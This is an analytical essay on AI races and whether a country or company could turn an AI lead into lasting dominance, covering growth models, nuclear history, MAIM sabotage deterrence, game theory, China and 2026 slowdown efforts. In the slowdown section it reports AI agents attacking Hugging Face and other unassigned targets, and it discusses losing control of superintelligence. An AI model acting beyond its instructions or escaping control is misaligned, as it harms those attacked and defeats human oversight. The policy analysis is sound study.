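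In the equation Forethought uses, a country's growth rate is proportional to its size. If two countries do not trade, and one starts with an output of 60 and annual growth of 6% while the other starts with 40 and 4%, the larger one has 69% of their combined output after ten years, 86% after fifteen and 93% after sixteen. By then it is growing at 150% a year. Soon afterwards the equation gives an infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period. Within that period, as in an intelligence explosion, the ratio between the two outputs keeps growing even though the smaller country stays the same number of years behind.

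If the United States had 25% of world output and refused to trade, the countries producing the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with partners. Forethought considers a share that large plausible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise relative to the rest of the world would take the United States from 25% to about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

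No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would be expensive. An isolated United States would have to reproduce decades of work by ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third. A country that expected its economy to double every year might accept that loss, or it might withdraw from trade gradually and avoid most of it.

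The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that the technology would spread to other countries. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would make the most money by selling AI services abroad, for example to German manufacturers. The AI systems would show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. To outgrow the rest of the world, the American government would have to forbid much of this trade, which would make Americans poorer in the short run and annoy their allies. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop the technology spreading. It thinks the most likely case is that the United States and its allies form a bloc and extend today's export controls to outgrow authoritarian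 countries.

A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, expects diffusion to weaken because, once AI systems do the research, few people will know anything worth leaking and a spy cannot take a job in a company staffed by AI. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the world, provided other countries neither attack it nor impose a very strong embargo.

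That is a large condition, and Forethought deliberately leaves military intervention out of its analysis. If the leader's economy grows 30% a year, the rest of the world has about five years before it makes up less than half of the world economy, and 24 before its share falls to 1%. In that time, other governments could pool their markets, withhold raw materials and chipmaking machines, seize the leader's factories on their soil, or build nuclear weapons. Growth of 100% a year would leave them much less time, but growth that fast would also be hard to miss.

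A company would have even less time. Forethought supposes that the leading AI company acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before others match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To overtake that, the company's capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. If it doubled once a year, as Forethought estimated for the period soon after AGI, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. A later note says faster doubling is more plausible if the company has already been through an intelligence explosion in software.

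Even 99% of world output might not give the leader control of everyone else. North Korea's economy is tiny beside those of the United States, China and South Korea, yet Fearon points out that its nuclear weapons protect it well against invasion and that American wealth has not persuaded it to give them up. A very rich leader could settle most matters of trade and technology without consulting such a state, but it could not safely depose that state's government. To do so, it would have to use its wealth to find a way to defeat deterrence, so it would still depend on the military route.

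However, wealth could make a lead permanent. Forethought suggests that a country could use a temporary lead to claim most of the energy and materials in the solar system, and so stay ahead even after others caught up technologically. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so far more is available in space. A country with 60% of world output might secure only 60% of those resources, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything. Rivals would have good reason to prevent such a takeover while they still could.

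### Political influence

Amodei also worries that a leader in AI might take over without open war, using only surveillance and propaganda, so that there is no clear moment at which a nuclear response would be appropriate. Its AI could break into computer systems, read a country's private communications and identify likely opponents. A chatbot that someone had talked to for years could gradually change that person's opinions.

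Deterrence offers little protection here, since no government would launch missiles over a slow change in public opinion. But the leader would need constant access to people in the other country, and its messages would have to outweigh everything else they heard. It would also need officials and officers there to act on their new opinions, and local people to arrest the dissidents it could identify through surveillance from abroad.

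Fearon calls it "fanciful" to think that AI could persuade huge majorities to support whatever its owner wanted. He expects more propaganda to produce more distrust and division, as social media have done. Such distrust and division could badly weaken a rival that needed to mobilise for a crisis, but a population that trusts nobody is also hard for a foreign power to direct.

Amodei's evidence is that some users already form romantic attachments to chatbots or develop delusions while talking to them. This shows that AI can strongly affect individuals, but it is weak evidence that a foreign state could win the allegiance of a whole country whose people were also hearing counterarguments from their government, newspapers and rival AI systems. Amodei thinks a country with comparable AI could defend itself, so the danger is greatest for countries without it.

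This route also suits autocracies better than it suits the coalition Amodei wants in the lead. An autocratic government can block foreign services and punish people who use them, while a democracy leaves its media mostly open. Even if the coalition's AI services got past such blocks, open societies would still be easier to target.

Influencing other countries takes much less than controlling them. They may follow a leader because they want its medicines or AI models, as the offer in Amodei's entente strategy assumes. This influence lasts as long as they cannot get something nearly as good elsewhere, and Chinese open-weight models already give many of them an alternative.

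### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. If an advantage in weapons turned easily into control over rivals, those four years should show it.

The American monopoly on atomic bombs brought influence but not much control. It reassured western Europe and served as a warning to Moscow. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had bombed Hiroshima, but the aircraft sent to Britain could not carry atomic bombs. The United States supplied the city by air until the blockade ended. The monopoly did not force Soviet troops out of eastern Europe, prevent Communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, or stop the Soviet Union from developing its own bomb.

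The United States did not obtain a settlement either. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy and offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the early nuclear age, attributes the failure of such proposals partly to a lack of American interest and partly to Stalin's distrust. Stalin responded to American strength by building a bomb as fast as he could. This precedent counts against Aschenbrenner's proposal that the winner offer its rivals a settlement from a position of strength.

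The United States had practical reasons for restraint. For much of the period it had few bombs, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning much of western Europe. American officials also thought they had more time, because their intelligence services considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. There were moral and political objections too, though not everyone shared them. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

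These four years therefore do not show which things the United States was unable to do and which it chose not to do. A more ruthless government with the same weapons might have attempted more, especially by 1949, when the American arsenal was larger.

The comparison with AI is also imperfect in ways that help each side. Atomic bombs did not design better bombs, so the American lead did not grow by itself. The bombs could only destroy, which made it hard to believe that the United States would use them in a dispute over Prague. An AI leader might be able to disable a rival's weapons or datacentres without killing many people, which would make it easier to act. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack in 1945, whereas Russia and China have them now. The Soviet Union was also four years behind, while AI followers have recently been months behind.

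AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that the arms race that followed the US nuclear monopoly brought the United States closer to destruction than it had ever been. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two.

### Attacks on a leader before it wins

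A state that expects to lose its independence to superintelligence has a strong reason to act before the leader finishes building it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a leader to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, it might keep the project secret, or the race might be close enough for the rivals to think they can win. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible because the facilities are so large. In a close race, the leader can't be sure of winning.

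A simple inequality shows when an attack might look worthwhile:

p × s × D > q × W

Here p is the chance that the project would let the leader dominate the rival if there were no attack, s is the chance that an attack prevents this, and D is the harm of being dominated. The chance that the attack starts a major war is q, and W is the harm of that war. Suppose the rival considers domination as bad as war, puts p at 40%, and puts s at 50%. It would accept up to a 20% risk of major war. If it puts p at only 5%, the acceptable risk falls to 2.5%. The decision depends on the rival's own estimate of p, which may be badly wrong. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

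Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope to turn this danger into a source of stability. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.) They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start by covertly spoiling training runs and eventually bomb datacentres. Rivals would have reason to do this whether they expected the project to succeed or to lose control of its AI, since either outcome would endanger them.

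"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that sabotaging a rival's AI project is easy enough that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the present situation. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that states make clear how they would escalate, build datacentres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. If MAIM works, it deters every state from trying for a strategic monopoly, so none gains one.

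Others doubt that this arrangement would hold for long. Barnett and Scher think it is stable only while states can see and damage one another's projects. Security would have to keep out terrorists but not rival governments. Frontier training now takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes projects visible and vulnerable, but this could change. The arrangement also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan, because a national project with excellent security would prevent quiet sabotage and leave rivals to choose between a missile attack and doing nothing.

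Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, because a government that does not understand the threat will not be deterred by it. They also expect MAIM to be temporary because hardware and algorithms will improve. They do not reject it outright, since a race would also raise the danger of escalation, and the delay that deterrence brings would leave more time to make AI safe.

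A rival might hold back from attacking the leader's AI projects for several reasons. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China could prefer to let the Americans get there first, steal the results and make better use of them. Sabotaging American laboratories would interfere with that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company. Large attacks on American soil would be easy to trace and risk nuclear retaliation. Small ones would be easier to deny but might achieve little against an industry with many laboratories and datacentres. Still, Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse.

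Mueller notes that a state that already had AGI might also attack its rivals to preserve its advantage. This may be the most direct way to turn a temporary lead into a permanent one, since a few months of superiority in cyberattacks might set back every competing project by years. But the rivals would know this, which gives them a reason to strike first or to spread out their facilities. In the early 1960s the United States was vastly stronger than China and seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

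*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) concludes that the United States should worry less about winning and more about surviving the transition. It recommends making the AI industry harder to disable and preparing to counter new weapons, whoever develops them.

### Which leads would be decisive

Nuclear-armed rivals would be the hardest to control. A leader in AI would have to disarm them with high confidence of success, or capture their governments without provoking a war, before they copied its technology or attacked it. Having models several months ahead of theirs would be far from enough by itself. It could be enough only if those months fell during an intelligence explosion and the leader's AI then found a weakness that rivals could not repair in time. That is possible, but many things would have to go right for the leader.

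A much smaller lead might decide a war against a state with no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf. A leader could therefore dominate a large part of the world and still have to bargain with China or Russia. Such a world would be very unequal, and dangerous for weak countries, but it would not have a single winner.

An economic lead becomes decisive more slowly. The United States and its allies, which already produce more than half of world output, are best placed to achieve such a lead. To use that position, they would have to agree for years on which countries to exclude and stop their own companies from selling to them. Meanwhile, the excluded countries would look for ways to copy, embargo or attack them.

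Most other leads give a country only an advantage over its rivals. Better cyberweapons, more persuasive propaganda or richer AI companies can help it win particular disputes, perhaps with great harm to the loser, but the loser can usually recover. A lead is most likely to become permanent if the leader uses it to prevent that recovery, for instance by destroying rivals' datacentres or cutting off their supply of chips. A government would have to order either action, and it could decide not to.

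## How belief in an inevitable winner can create the race it predicts

Critics think that belief in the inevitability premise can help make it true. The premise is a forecast of what companies and governments will do, and the people who run them can read it. Anyone who believes that one actor will end up beyond challenge has an extra reason to hurry.

A government or company that expects a single winner, and fears it will be someone else, might spend more, shorten its safety tests and stop sharing its research. Rivals would notice the spending and secrecy but could not tell whether the aim was defence or domination, so they would speed up as well. The first actor would then see everyone racing, conclude that restraint was always hopeless, and speed up again.

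This race can develop even if nobody is reckless. The trust premise is that a trustworthy actor ought to win, and most people who build AI think they are more trustworthy than their competitors. A Chinese official, an American general and the head of a safety-minded company can therefore each conclude that they must not slow down.

Belief in an inevitable winner matters here only if it changes what people do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but thinks money mostly determines how emerging technologies develop. If companies would race for customers and investors anyway, the belief adds little, and rules that change what is profitable would achieve more than changing people's minds. The belief could also lead every developer to race without any of them winning, since close competition may leave several developers level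 for years, as it had up to 2026.

### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman use game theory to argue that restraint is not hopeless. They treat a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. The table shows their payoffs from the point of view of one of two states. (Their own version lists both states' payoffs, and fits their text only if the first number in each cell belongs to the state in the columns.)

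| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Each state does best by holding back if its rival holds back and by racing if its rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. People who call the race inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so two rational states always end up racing.

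The state has to choose without knowing what its rival will do. Let p be the chance it gives to the rival holding back, and W the payoff from racing alone, which is 2 in the table. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth Wp + (1 − p). Holding back is better if:

p > 1 ÷ (11 − W)

| Payoff from racing alone (W) | Holding back is best if p is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
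| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | never |

With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race. They therefore believe an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. But the confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back rises quickly as the prize for racing alone approaches 10, the value of mutual restraint. If the prize is greater than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

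Suppose both states start with W at 6 and p at 30%. Both hold back, since p is above the 20% threshold. Then one government becomes convinced that superintelligence would give it lasting military dominance, and raises W to 8, though nothing else has changed. Its threshold rises to 33%, which is above its p, so it races. The other government sees this, lowers p to zero, and races too. Each ends up with 1 instead of 10, and neither can do better by stopping alone.

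Much therefore depends on how large W really is. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the conversion premise must also accept that racing is extremely dangerous, because the sudden leap in capability that a decisive victory requires would leave developers the least time to learn how to control the AI. This is a good answer to someone who thinks superintelligence will be both all-powerful and easy to build safely. But it will not restrain a government that is confident of keeping control, because that government will assign W a high value whether or not that is justified.

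Katzke and Futerman give an example of how such a government might reason. Washington thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if it doesn't. It regards losing control and Chinese dominance as equally bad. Washington therefore builds, because building carries a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back carries a 20% chance. If it put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, it would hold back. If Beijing reasons the same way, it now faces a nearly certain American project instead of a merely possible one.

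They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Their own proposal depends on governments believing that a rival is likely enough to hold back, rather than on such selflessness. Governments could build that belief through inspections or through promises conditional on the other side's behaviour.

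Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance also tend to expose secrets that the inspected state needs for its security. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need huge datacentres and would look different from ordinary AI development. The second reason was more convincing in December 2024, when they gave it, than it is now. AI companies use versions of the models they sell to do their own research, so an inspector could count the chips in a datacentre and still struggle to tell what they were for.

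Tegmark's reply to the entente strategy is more radical because he denies that anyone can win. *The AGI Entente Delusion* distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which everyone loses as soon as anyone finishes. He considers the race to build AGI a suicide race, since developers are much closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. On this view, both numbers in the bottom row of the payoff table would fall to 0, and a state would gain nothing by racing even if it were certain that its rival would race.

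Tegmark supports building "tool AI", meaning controllable systems for particular purposes such as medical research. He wants the United States and China each to impose safety standards that would keep their own companies from building AGI until they could show it was controllable. He argues that neither government would have to trust the other at first, because each would be protecting itself from its own companies. The two could then work together to stop anyone else.

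His conclusion depends on how likely developers are to lose control. If loss of control is almost certain, the winner's identity hardly matters and the entente strategy has no purpose, but if the chance is one in ten, a government that fears its rival may accept the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI has a fixed probability of disaster and argues that careful developers can make the risks very small. Both men are judging systems that nobody has built.

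### A race among several teams

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, offers another argument for concentration, based on game theory. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

The model assigns each team a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, m. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0, at which disaster is certain, to 1, at which there is no risk. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and only that team's safety level affects the chance of disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 0, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

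Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the best team leads the next by d. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − d. Overtaking is worth about s − d to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will overtake if s × e is greater than d, so the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of at most d ÷ e.

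With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e falls to 0.4, that chance falls to 50%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

Averaging over all the levels of skill that the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Maximum skill (m) | Enmity (e) | Teams | If no team knows any team's skill | If every team knows every team's skill |
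|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% | 45% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every case, because the best two are likely to be closer in skill. A wider range of skill makes it safer, because a team that is far behind cannot catch up by neglecting safety. The race is more dangerous when teams know one another's skill, which surprised Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A team that learns it is slightly behind has a reason to take more risk, and the leader has to respond.

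The results for enmity support the critics. Someone who believes that losing is permanent will regard a rival's victory as much worse than someone who expects another chance would, so they will accept more danger to prevent it.

The results for the number of teams support the other side, because they give a reason to merge projects or welcome a clear leader. They also fit Aschenbrenner's argument that a competitor far ahead can be careful without losing its lead. Rendall and colleagues worry that when there are many projects, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence, and several of the people running them dismissed concerns about safety.

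But the same results count against founding a new company to be the careful one, since a strong newcomer adds a team to the race and often narrows the gap between the leading teams. The model treats the burden of safety as fixed, so it leaves out Karnofsky's hope that such a company can reduce that burden for all the others.

The model also assumes much of what the argument for a single winner is meant to prove. There is one prize, the first team to finish takes it, and nobody gets a second turn. The teams cannot negotiate or check on one another. A leader that is sure of winning always uses the rest of its lead for safety, because extra speed is worth nothing to it. A real leader might prefer to use that lead to increase sales, or to get further ahead in case a rival attacked its datacentres. The model helps show how fear of a rival leads to carelessness, but it gives no independent evidence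 that the race will have a winner.

### The German bomb, Google and OpenAI

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, largely written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous December and Germany did start a research programme. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the work. In November 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon, but the Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat left that winter, the only scientist to resign from Los Alamos because the original reason for the bomb had gone.

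In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet project.

Believers in a race can argue that starting the bomb project was reasonable, because in 1941 nobody in Washington or London could rule out a German bomb, and being wrong would have been catastrophic if Germany had been close. The case does not refute them, but it does show that a race can begin against an opponent who is barely competing, continue after everyone involved knows this, and bring in a competitor who might otherwise have started later.

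The leading AI companies also began with a fear that someone else would develop AI first. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. The email, which became public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, contains both the inevitability premise and the trust premise. Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

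The founders soon began to suspect each other as well. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over who would control a new company, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, emailed Musk and Altman. He reminded Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent a dictatorship based on AGI, and that Musk feared Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind might create one. He objected that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk create one himself. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI five years later.

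OpenAI's 2018 charter shows that its leaders understood the danger. They wrote that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, they promised to stop competing and help it. A trust dilemma calls for this kind of conditional commitment, but OpenAI kept the right to judge whether another project deserved its help.

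Several senior OpenAI researchers left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year. Amodei says they wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed, so that others would copy its methods. He calls this a "race to the top", and says it does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that the approach works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead "accelerates the field".

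In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the concession is fatal. Anthropic pushes its rivals towards both better safety practices and superintelligence, and he thinks those practices are still far from good enough to justify pushing them towards superintelligence.

Amodei wrote his account five years after the company began, so it is weaker evidence of the founders' motives than a document from the time would be. Still, the sequence fits the mechanism closely. Fear of Google's power led to OpenAI, distrust inside OpenAI led to Anthropic and contributed to xAI, and each new company added a competitor at the frontier. Google responded too, merging its two AI laboratories in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But ChatGPT also threatened search, Google's main source of income, which Google had reason to defend even if it did not expect any company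 to win decisively. The founding documents explain why new competitors appeared, but much of their speed afterward was due to money.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The American case for racing usually depends on China. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that belief in a single winner is common among American policymakers and think tanks. If China's leaders share this belief and are acting on it, the race exists whatever Americans think. If not, American efforts to win could start one.

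Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that a race is under way. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. At least in public, China neither talks nor behaves as if it is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the subject and concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

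They point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and benefit from the policies they recommend. Such exaggeration has precedents. Around 1960, many American politicians and air force officers warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but by then the United States was already building hundreds.

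The US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, either. Rendall and colleagues mention its decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that computing power would decide who ruled the world would be unlikely to let its main rival buy it.

On the other side, DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive announced in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. Chinese developers have also worked hard to get chips and to distil American models. But this is evidence about companies rather than the government, and companies that were following the leaders and wanted to sell good products would do much the same. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for using AI throughout the economy but none for building superintelligence.

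A secret state project is harder to rule out, since officials would be unlikely to mention one in speeches even if it existed. But it would need many advanced chips, which China is short of, and American intelligence agencies would be looking for the datacentres. On balance, the public record supports Rendall and colleagues' view of Chinese policy up to 2026, though they acknowledge that it is much less reassuring about the future. Chinese leaders may feel compelled to race if they become convinced that the United States is racing, and American leaders have repeatedly told them that it is. A Chinese official could read *2028*, in which Anthropic urges democracies to protect their lead, as sensible caution by a competitor or as a plan to keep China permanently behind.

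Sharing safety information could help even without an agreement. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### The attempts to slow down in 2026

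Defenders of the argument reply that belief in a winner may have helped start the race, but the race is now under way, and dropping out would change only who wins. In the trust dilemma, this means setting p at zero, which makes racing the right choice. Karnofsky made the same judgement about Anthropic's competitors, and Amodei made it about authoritarian states when he called a substantial slowdown untenable in January 2026.

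By September, Amodei had become less sure. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Earlier calls for a pause had made little sense to him because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

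His plan had three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else. The essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from employees of AI companies.

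Other companies responded quickly. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could choose not to release what they developed. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan and that Anthropic and xAI were still raising or seeking large sums from investors.

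The claim that one company's restraint changes nothing was too strong, since OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment almost at once. But evaluators do not themselves slow anything down, and OpenAI copied the step that set it back least in the race.

Alberto's blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a proposed AI slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Here, the belief in a single winner served directly as a reason not to hold back.

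Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the essay an attempt to preserve American hegemony and exclude China from the governance of AI. The plan gave the newspaper some grounds for this charge. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wanted any slowdown to leave China behind the United States, and backed tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. From an American point of view, those controls let the United States slow down without losing its lead, but they make the slowdown look to China like a way of racing. The Toda Peace Institute makes a related criticism of Amodei's coalition of democracies. It argues that an engineered virus or an AI that escaped control would not stop at the coalition's borders, so the countries outside it need to be part of any solution.

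The US and Chinese governments stayed in contact. In September, after Trump hosted Xi Jinping, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but neither side can use it to check whether the other is holding back.

The companies have since had practical difficulties in keeping their promises. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October, with privileges similar to employees'. Mowshowitz thinks that both Anthropic and OpenAI are giving evaluators less than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. This is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, at the level of companies.

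At the end of November, Anthropic went further. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could get longer. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

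Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is what the defenders would predict, but it is weak evidence for their answer because Google must have begun training those models before Anthropic announced its delay. Nobody can yet say whether Google will respond with its own delay or treat Anthropic's as an opportunity.

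Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If capability doubles every four months, a company that loses six weeks falls behind by a factor of about 1.3. If it doubled every month, as it might in an intelligence explosion, the same delay would leave the company behind by a factor of 2.6. A company that slows down alone therefore loses much less ground now than it would later, so waiting for proof of an intelligence explosion will make slowing down harder.

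A law would reduce this disadvantage by slowing the leading American companies together. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone uses a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. He wants the rule to be compulsory because a single company that ignored it could endanger the public. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders consider a slowdown insufficient and have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress makes some legislation more likely, though Trump could veto it.

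None of these proposals would bind China, and Amodei still describes a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, and suspects he would not. His answer is what a rival most needs to know in a trust dilemma. If the Chinese government expected American companies to carry on even if China stopped, it would have no reason to stop.

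## Would a trustworthy winner stay trustworthy?

A government deciding whether to hold back has to guess what its rival would do with a victory, and so does anyone deciding whether to help a particular company or country win. The trust premise depends on people being able to guess correctly.

Their trust could turn out to be misplaced in four ways:

1. Selection. The race favours competitors with fewer scruples, so the winner was never as trustworthy as it looked.
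2. Corruption. Power changes the people who hold it.
3. Lost incentives. The winner behaved well because it needed voters, customers, staff or allies, and it no longer needs them.
4. Succession. Other people take over the organisation.

A winner whose good intentions never changed could still do great harm through bad judgement, so trust requires competence too.

These risks matter even if each is small in any one year, because a permanent winner faces them every year. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the winner turns bad for whatever reason, and that nobody can remove it once it has. The chance that it is still good after n years is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82% after ten years, 36% after fifty and 13% after a hundred.

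Ordinary governments turn bad too, but people can remove many of them. If a government has the same 2% chance of turning bad each year, and a bad one has a 25% chance each year of being replaced by a good one, the country is well governed about 93% of the time over the long run. A winner that nobody can remove would need a yearly risk of turning bad of about 0.15% to have a 93% chance of still being good after fifty years.

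The first calculation is too pessimistic if some winners are much safer than others. Suppose half of the possible winners are incorruptible and the rest have a 4% chance of being corrupted each year. The average yearly risk starts at 2%, but the chance that the winner is still good after fifty years is 56%. Defenders of the argument can therefore say that choosing the winner carefully matters, but they still need a way to tell the two groups apart beforehand.

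### Who gets to the front

Competitors in a race gain from anything that makes them faster, including things a scrupulous competitor would refuse to do. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team can overtake a slightly more skilled one by caring less about safety. Real competitors can also break promises or hide bad test results. Suppose one serious competitor in twenty would abuse a victory, and each such competitor is three times as likely to win as each of the others. The chance that the winner would abuse the victory is then about 14%, compared with 5% if all were equally likely to win.

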